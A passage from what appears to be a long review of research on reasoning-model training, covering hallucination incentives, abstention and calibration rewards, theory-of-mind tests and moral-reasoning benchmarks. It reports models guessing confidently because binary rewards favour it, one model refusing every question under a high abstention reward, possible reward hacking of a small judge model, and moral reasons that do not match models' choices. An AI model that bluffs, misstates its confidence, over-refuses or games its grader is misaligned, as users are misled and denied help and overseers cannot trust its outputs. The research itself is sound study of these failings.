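Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The law was certainly in all three models' training data, so this looks like a failure to use it unprompted. But the paper does not report a version in which the prompt identified the numbers as forces, so some of the failure could be due to the length of the task, which required writing out 450 values. The test also covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

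Rewarding correct answers may do little to fix this. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that such rewards provide limited evidence that an answer rests on the right physical cause, such as an object's material or the moment two objects touch.

None of these studies measured whether physics training improves reasoning about law, business or everyday decisions. Outside physics, Prabhudesai and colleagues report an effect only on maths. Their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 78.4% to 82.8% on MATH500 and from 10.8% to 12.5% on AIME, a difference of four more correct answers in 240 attempts on AIME. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of six subjects is the closest to a wider test. In that comparison, training on science questions helped with maths and code but did little for logic puzzles.

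Elon Musk's claim that the tools of physics apply to any arena in life is untested as a claim about training AI. It is somewhat plausible, because some habits from physics are useful elsewhere. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its waiting list keeps growing. If 120 patients join each week and 110 leave, the list grows by 10 a week. Physicists use the same calculation for water in a tank, so practice with simulated tanks might help a model set it up without being told to. To explain why only 110 patients leave, the model would need facts about the hospital's staff, beds and appointments, which the laws of physics don't provide.

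## Error, confidence and declining to answer

A model that lacks the information to explain why a hospital treats only 110 patients a week should decline to give a reason instead of inventing a staff shortage. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Training on checkable answers can prevent some of them by improving a model's reasoning, but it can also teach the model to answer when it should decline.

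### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most training and testing rewards it. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so even a wild guess is the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

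The same incentive operates during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model answers a question eight times under GRPO, guessing four times and saying "I don't know" four times, and one guess is right. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven replies get −0.38 each, so training discourages the honest replies as much as the wrong guesses. If all four guesses are wrong, every advantage is 0, so training doesn't penalize the guesses.

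Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a chance p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a confidence of 0.6 would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should decline. With a confidence of 0.8 it would expect 0.2, so it should answer.

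The reward helps explain why hallucinations persist through later training, but many begin in pretraining, even when the text contains no false statements. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Better reasoning fixes some kinds of error. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was instructed to answer only if it knew. Reasoning step by step would not have helped there, because the date cannot be worked out from the question.

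### Maths problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement learning on maths makes models less likely to decline to answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable by deleting a condition, making one vague, adding an impossible one, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

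In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single answer. The numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

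Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 87% really were unanswerable. The final test used 246 problems that people had verified. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Four models were trained on about 40,000 ordinary maths problems, then tested on a separate set of unanswerable maths problems labelled by people. The share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer fell from 30% before training to 8% after it. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. None of the models was good at declining before training, and in the worst cases training removed more than 80% of a model's refusals.

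The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
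| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

Including a small share of unanswerable problems in the training data made the three larger models much better at declining to answer such problems. Their accuracy barely changed on MATH-500 but fell by 3 to 10 points on the 40 harder AMC problems. The smallest model hardly improved at declining unanswerable maths problems when they made up 10% of the training data, but it declined about 90% of them when they made up 30%.

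The result for factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because all 1,032 of them were unanswerable, such as "where are all aliens located?". A model that had learned to decline every question outside maths would have scored 100%.

### The drop in reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some of these have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out essential information. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply declined to give a definite answer, and its judgments matched human labels about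 88% of the time on a sample.

Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. These were s1.1, with 32 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They also declined less often in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the four datasets in those subjects by taking ordinary exam questions and deleting everything before the final question.

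When s1.1 could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly but was no better at declining to answer, and was worse at it on one set of maths problems. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

Both reasoning models behind the 24% drop were trained to imitate written solutions, so the drop doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The models may have learned from those solutions to always reach an answer. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. It declined to answer less often after RLVR. On questions with missing context, however, its rate of declining had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

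In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. They tested six families of openly available models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at declining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary chat versions were generally better at declining.

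The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. They needed at most about a quarter of that reasoning to identify the missing information. In an experiment, 83 people identified unanswerable questions much more often than chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

### Teaching models to spot a faulty question

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to make models stop reasoning once they had found the gap. Their reward is

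0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning that comes after the gap is noticed)

Suppose a model identifies a missing number in sentence 10, writes another 30 sentences and then correctly declines to answer. Its score is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12, its score is 0.92. A model could also raise its score by identifying the gap later, but the researchers checked for this and did not find it.

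After this training, four models declined to answer unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%), but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding only the right reply, with no bonus for brevity, also made models decline more often and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The bonus mainly helped by shortening the reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the models wrote an average of 591 tokens with it and 1,170 without it.

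In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say when it couldn't answer a question and to explain what was missing. For an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified the problem. For an answerable question, it received 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

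The next table compares their model, Abstain-R1, with several alternatives. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
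| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 12.9% | 8.5% | 52.2% |

Training without unanswerable questions produced the most right answers among the small models, but the resulting model almost never declined to answer. Abstain-R1 answered 10 percentage points fewer of the answerable questions correctly and about 10 points fewer incorrectly. When it answered, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained without unanswerable questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

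When the prompt included five examples, only one of them unanswerable, the starting model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. The small model could therefore already recognise many faulty questions, but without the examples it usually tried to answer them.

Abstain-R1's reward still encourages guessing when a question is answerable but the model lacks the answer, because a wrong guess earns 0 and an honest "I don't know" earns −1. Without that penalty, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions. But with it, training teaches the model to find faults in questions, not to recognise when it lacks an answer. Shi and colleagues' reward doesn't teach this either, though it gives 0 for both a wrong guess and an honest refusal.

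### Teaching models to admit ignorance

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, rewarded declining on questions that did have answers. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a fixed amount a, which they varied. A model with a chance p of being right should answer when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, or in other words when

p > (1 + a)/2

The test used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers plus "I don't know". The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for two small models.

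| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Qwen, 4 billion: right / wrong / declined | Granite, 2 billion: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

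The models responded to the reward much as the formula predicts. At −0.5, even a random choice between four answers breaks even, and neither model ever declined. At 0.3, Qwen's shares of right and wrong answers each fell by 17 percentage points from their levels before training, and 82% of the answers it still gave were right, up from 71%. Granite stopped answering. There was some reason for this, because at its usual accuracy, answering everything would have earned slightly less than 0 per question on average.

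The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The broad pattern is clear, but the best reward for one model can be useless for another.

The method also failed when a model hardly ever declined to begin with. Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended maths problems before training, and to none after training with a reward of −0.25, because there were almost no such replies to strengthen. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it got better at maths. When the researchers first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then used a reward of −0.5, it declined 39% of the maths problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong.

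### Stating confidence as a number

A model can give its best answer and state how likely that answer is to be right, instead of choosing between answering and declining. People can then decide whether a 60% chance of being right is good enough for a film recommendation or a drug dose. This is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right.

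Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. They subtracted the Brier score, used for marking forecasts, from the usual reward:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and q equals p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The average reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that probability as its confidence.

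The researchers trained some copies of the model on maths and others on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages. For some of these questions, they removed the relevant paragraphs. They measured the *calibration error* by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, its error is 0.20.

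| Training | Accuracy, practised subject | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (compared with reading questions) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reading questions, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reading questions, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Before training (compared with maths) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
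| Maths, usual reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the usual reward lowered the calibration error in the subject the model practised, but apparently only because more of its answers were right. A model that gets 63.0% of answers right and claims complete certainty every time has a calibration error of 0.37, which matches the measured error. On other tests, where accuracy improved less, this certainty made the error larger than before training.

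The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy in the subject the model practised, and it greatly improved calibration. Compared with the usual reward, it roughly halved calibration error on other tests even when the model trained on maths alone, so calibration learned from checkable maths can carry over to factual questions. But the remaining error of 0.25 is large enough that a user who relied on the model's stated confidence in subjects it hadn't practised would often be badly misled.

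Asking the model to reflect more helped much less than changing the reward. The researchers took the model trained on reading questions with the usual reward and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Factual errors in commercial models

Early reasoning models seemed to make more factual errors and to decline to answer less often. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models.

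According to OpenAI, that rise did not continue in its own models. Its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning, though hallucination remains hard to eliminate completely. If this is right, a model can reason more without making more factual errors. But this is a developer's description of its own 2025 model, so it can't establish how often the models released in 2026 get facts wrong.

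The tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that openly available models still had trouble declining to answer in 2026. They don't establish whether factual errors also remained a problem, because a model can remember facts well and still fail to notice that a question has no answer.

### The subject or the reward

Mathematics itself is not the main cause of overconfidence. Damani and colleagues found the same apparent certainty in models trained on reading questions with the usual reward. Shi and colleagues used the same algorithm and mostly the same maths problems to teach models both to guess and to decline.

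All-or-nothing marking doesn't always cause the problem either. Shi and colleagues' improved training still scored every reply 1 or 0, but it worked because "I don't know" could score 1. This marking fails when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, because a guess might score 1, while an honest "I don't know" scores 0. Those cases need a penalty for wrong answers or a reward for accurate confidence.

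The choice of subject does contribute indirectly, because developers pick problems with known answers. A model trained on thousands of competition problems has had no practice with unanswerable ones. In maths, developers can easily correct this by deleting a condition from a problem, which usually makes it unanswerable, and having a mathematician confirm that it is. Correcting it is harder in medicine, where two doctors may disagree about whether a patient's symptoms are enough for a diagnosis, so developers may not know when to reward "I don't know".

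## Social and moral reasoning

Moral questions make it harder to argue that formal training gives AI systems better judgement. Logic only preserves truth from premises to a conclusion. It doesn't supply moral premises or determine how much each one counts. Suppose a patient with a treatable inherited disease asks his doctors not to tell his sister, who may have it too. Doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can often order another test, but no test will settle what they should do about the sister.

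### Two valid arguments

One doctor might argue that they should keep a secret when a patient asks them to, and this patient has asked, so they should not tell his sister. Another might argue that they should warn anyone at risk of a serious disease that they can treat, and the sister is at risk, so they should tell her. Lean accepts both arguments:

```lean
variable (AskedForSecrecy SisterAtRisk ShouldTellHer : Prop)

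example (fact : AskedForSecrecy)
    (rule : AskedForSecrecy → ¬ShouldTellHer) :
    ¬ShouldTellHer := rule fact

example (fact : SisterAtRisk)
    (rule : SisterAtRisk → ShouldTellHer) :
    ShouldTellHer := rule fact
```

Both facts are true and both arguments are valid, so a proof checker can't determine which argument to follow. A doctor who accepts both rules can derive a contradiction, so she knows that at least one of them needs an exception, but not which one. If she decides that confidentiality gives way when a disease is treatable, it follows that she should tell the sister. Someone who cares more about patients' trust in doctors could reject that exception without making a logical mistake.

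Experts can also argue well for opposite conclusions. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, two groups of experts wrote arguments for opposite choices in the same 30 dilemmas. A judge model scored the strongest arguments using criteria specific to each dilemma, and the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

Clear inference still matters in ethics. If a doctor warns one patient's sister but not another's, and the cases differ only in the patients' wealth, checking for consistency would expose the mistake. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities: noticing the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. Logic could help most with the last. The paper also cites a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral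 judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A more consistent model would make fewer such mistakes, even if its values were no better.

### Inferring what other people believe

Many social and moral decisions depend on what other people know and want. Psychologists call the ability to infer this *theory of mind*, and often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one story from a test called HiToM, Sophia puts a green pepper in a blue bottle. Jacob then leaves the room, and Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry. Jacob still thinks it is in the blue bottle. A question about what Jacob believes is first-order, and a question about what Lily thinks Jacob believes is second-order. HiToM includes questions up to the fourth order.

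Such questions have definite answers, so a model trained to reason about maths might be expected to do well on them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on HiToM, on ToMATO, which is based on conversations, and on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of beliefs, desires and emotions. The table shows how the percentage of right answers changed from each ordinary model to a related reasoning model.

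| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same model with reasoning on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model with reasoning on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

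The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench, worse in every comparison on ToMATO, and worse in three of the five on HiToM. The Qwen comparisons are the best controlled because both modes use the same weights. Gaps of two or three points may mean little, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4% on HiToM in this comparison but 66.5% in another of the researchers' experiments.

DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly on fourth-order questions, getting 19.6% right, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of its HiToM errors were in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest also lowered its HiToM score, from 83.8% to 69.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps in maths because a model can check its intermediate steps, but that a model reasoning about beliefs has little to check its steps against and may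 abandon a correct first answer.

The length limit may also have caused some of the errors. The researchers generally limited replies to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English), so R1 may have reached the limit before answering. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Stopping it may have prevented overthinking, or just left room for an answer. The limit is less likely to explain the results on ToMATO, where long replies and wrong answers were less closely linked.

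The multiple-choice format also hurt the reasoning models. Each HiToM question comes with a long list of possible places, and removing the list raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Removing it also raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on, but lowered it from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off. When the reasoning models had the list, they often searched it for an answer they could justify instead of working out who had seen what.

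### Resistance to misleading wording

Reasoning seemed more useful in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). The researchers gave several models classic psychological tests, along with new stories designed to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns. Only Anthropic's Claude took the tests both with and without reasoning. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned two points. A nearly correct answer, or one that the model corrected when questioned, earned one.

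The classic false-belief stories were too easy to show a difference between Claude with reasoning and Claude without it. On the 14 misleading questions, Claude earned 20 of the 28 possible points with reasoning and 14 points without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it changed its answer when asked why.

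Reasoning did not help with every misleading story. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues intended the flower to be in plain view when Adu returns. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. No model earned points for either question about this story.

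De Haan and colleagues also analysed other researchers' results for older models. One test, FANToM, gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a certain type about a conversation. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 44.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. This resembles the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described in maths.

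Results from another test suggest that some of the gains came from models answering more often as if characters were mistaken. GPT-4o correctly answered 38.5% of questions about false beliefs and 80.5% of questions about true ones, while o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. A model that always treated characters as mistaken would score 100% and 0%. Raising the effort of o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, from low to high raised its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%. Its average remained 64.0%, so more reasoning seems to have made it more likely to treat beliefs as false but no better at tracking what people know.

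The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. Gong and colleagues measured accuracy on large sets of multiple-choice questions, some with four levels of nested belief. De Haan and colleagues used a few short stories, marked the explanations as well as the answers, and checked whether models resisted misleading wording. Reasoning could help a model avoid the obvious wrong answer in a short story but add mistakes when it has to track several people's beliefs. Neither study isolates the effect of maths training, since a reasoning mode also gives the model more time to work on each question.

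### Practising social questions

Reinforcement learning can improve social reasoning when the training questions are social. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions designed to defeat shortcuts such as picking the option that shares the most words with the story. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 87–88% on an easier test, scored below 61% on these questions, while human experts scored nearly 90%.

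The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 700 of the questions. The reward depended on the final answer and on how well the reasoning followed four steps: identifying social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and then choosing a response. Other models scored the reasoning on these steps. Repetitive, very short or very long reasoning lowered the reward.

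The 4-billion-parameter model then beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all eight social tests, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better overall than DeepSeek-R1. Six of the tests came from outside the training material, so the models had learned more than the answers to one kind of question. But all eight tests are multiple choice, and a model that can choose the best explanation of a white lie may still be tactless in conversation.

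As with forecasting and logic puzzles, these gains came from practising the skill itself, not from training on maths.

### Measuring moral reasoning

MoReBench tests the quality of moral reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. Some of its 1,000 scenarios are everyday questions, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Others involve decisions an AI agent might make alone, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with qualifications or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically damaging) to +3 (critically important). A judge model then checked which criteria a model's reasoning met.

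The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the scenarios and compared the results with the models' scores on AIME 2025 (maths), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many subjects) and Chatbot Arena (users' preferences). The correlations were between −0.245 and 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that these benchmarks can't predict how well a model reasons about moral questions.

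Fourteen models are too few to support such a firm conclusion. At the usual 95% confidence level, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Several models also came from the same developers, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

The scores may also depend on how much reasoning the judge could see. Open models supplied their full reasoning, but closed ones usually supplied only a summary, which could leave out points that would have met a criterion. This may partly explain why Google's Gemini models, which are strong at maths and programming, had the lowest scores for logical process. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps.

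Logical process here means explaining how conflicting considerations fit together. The paper's text gives 41.5% as the average share of these criteria that models met, but the scores in its table average 47.9%. By either figure, this was the weakest of the five aspects of reasoning the researchers measured. The best model met 65.1% of the criteria.

Models also had difficulty when the researchers supplied the moral premises by telling them which ethical theory to apply. In a separate set of 150 scenarios, average scores were 65.9% for Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, and 64.8% for a form of utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce. Scores were lower for Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and for a theory based on agreements between self-interested people (56.7%). The models may have seen more examples of reasoning based on the first two theories, or training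 on human preferences may have favoured it.

### A different task for the same models

Zhu and Lazar think the MoReBench scores underestimate the models. The human experts wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote analyses. A good analysis may omit many relevant points to develop a few of them. The experts' own strongest arguments scored only 0.53 and 0.55, which supports this objection.

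They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used a judge model to check how much of the human lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Share of human criteria covered by its own list | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
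| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.2% | 54.4% |

On average, the large models were only about 3 percentage points ahead of the small ones at listing the experts' considerations, but 15 percentage points ahead on ordinary answers. Knowing which considerations are relevant therefore seems easier for these models than using them in an argument. This supports Zhu and Lazar's view that models know more than their answers show, but a list doesn't show that a model can decide which consideration matters most.

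They also compared the points that appeared only in human lists with those that appeared only in lists from 11 models. In 100 cases, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points. GPT-5.4 helped judge which points were unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44. Without them, the ratio is still about 2.1, so any bias towards its own work would not explain the overall result. But more points do not necessarily make better moral reasoning, because some may be trivial.

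The human criteria had faults too. MoReBench asked its experts to write criteria that met a standard of generality, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the human rubrics failed to meet it. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Given a change this large, it is unwise to read a score of 50% as showing that a model is half as good at moral reasoning as it should be.

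### Reasons that sound mature

A model that can imitate moral reasoning may not use its stated reasons to decide. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They collected more than 600 answers, and judge models classified them using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through respect for law and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

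About 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% of people's. Only 10% were at stage 4, where about half of human answers fall. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, mostly gave answers at the highest stages. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training on human approval teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning, a pattern they call "moral ventriloquism".

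The high stages alone are weak evidence for this. Models learn from much philosophical and professional writing, so there is little reason to expect their answers to match those of a typical adult. Kasat and colleagues also criticise the models for reasoning at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. But two answers at stage 5 can rest on different principles and recommend different actions. Applying the same principles to different cases may also be a virtue.

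A mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence. Some models gave stage 5 and 6 reasons but made choices that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in some mid-sized models and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Reasoning training may therefore help models act on the principles they state, as the reply about consistency would predict, but the models' size could also explain the difference.

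It is also unclear what it means to assign a stage to a choice. Kohlberg classified people's reasons because people at any stage can reach the same decision. One person might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison, and another because of a principle about property. A clearer test would ask a model to state a principle and then give it a new case that the principle covers.

Kasat and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with models tuned for coding and for reasoning, and found that the type of training had no statistically significant effect on the stage of the answers. This comparison is weak evidence of whether the moral reasoning was good, because nearly all the answers were in the top two stages.

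### Training on moral dilemmas

Rubric rewards let developers use reinforcement learning on moral questions that have no single right answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used them to train two models on dilemmas from MoReBench. Each reply's score was the share of the rubric's positive weight it earned minus the share of the negative weight it triggered, so a reply with shares of 75% and 8% would score 0.67.

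Standard reinforcement learning can raise scores on moral reasoning when the reward measures moral reasoning. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with GRPO and to 0.67 with DAPO, a similar method that gave the best result. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.44 to 0.69 with DAPO. The experiment did not test whether training on maths would have any effect.

The final scores should be treated with caution because the paper does not state clearly which judge produced them. MoReBench's criteria came from people, but during training a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged whether each reply met them. The researchers had trained this judge to imitate GPT-5, and it agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on ordinary dilemmas and 69% of the time on questions about ethical theories. They describe GPT-5 as the benchmark's judge, but the small judge may have scored the trained models instead. If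 so, some of the improvement may come from the models learning what that judge accepts. The paper also does not give the sizes of the training and test sets.

The training may have taught the models a standard format for moral advice. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poorly made dress. The paper shows six replies from models trained by three methods. All six identify the people and interests involved, compare a positive review with an honest one, and recommend honest but constructive criticism along with a private message to the brand. This advice is sensible, but the benchmark allows more than one defensible conclusion, and none of the replies defends a different one.

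Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped high-scoring replies by meaning. In the six comparisons they show, replies to moral questions clustered more closely than solutions to maths problems. It is unclear whether this is due to the dilemmas or the rubrics. If a rubric gives points for mentioning everyone affected and offering practical steps, a careful compromise may be the easiest way to score well.

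### Code compared with helpfulness data

Training on code could also affect moral reasoning indirectly, by changing what a model learned earlier. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 coding examples and another on 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions and summarising text. They tested the models on questions about the treatment of animals and on a broader set about moral uncertainty.

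| Model | Animals, English | Animals, other languages | Moral uncertainty, English | Moral uncertainty, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% | – |
| After code | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% | 51.2% |
| After general help | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% | 52.3% |

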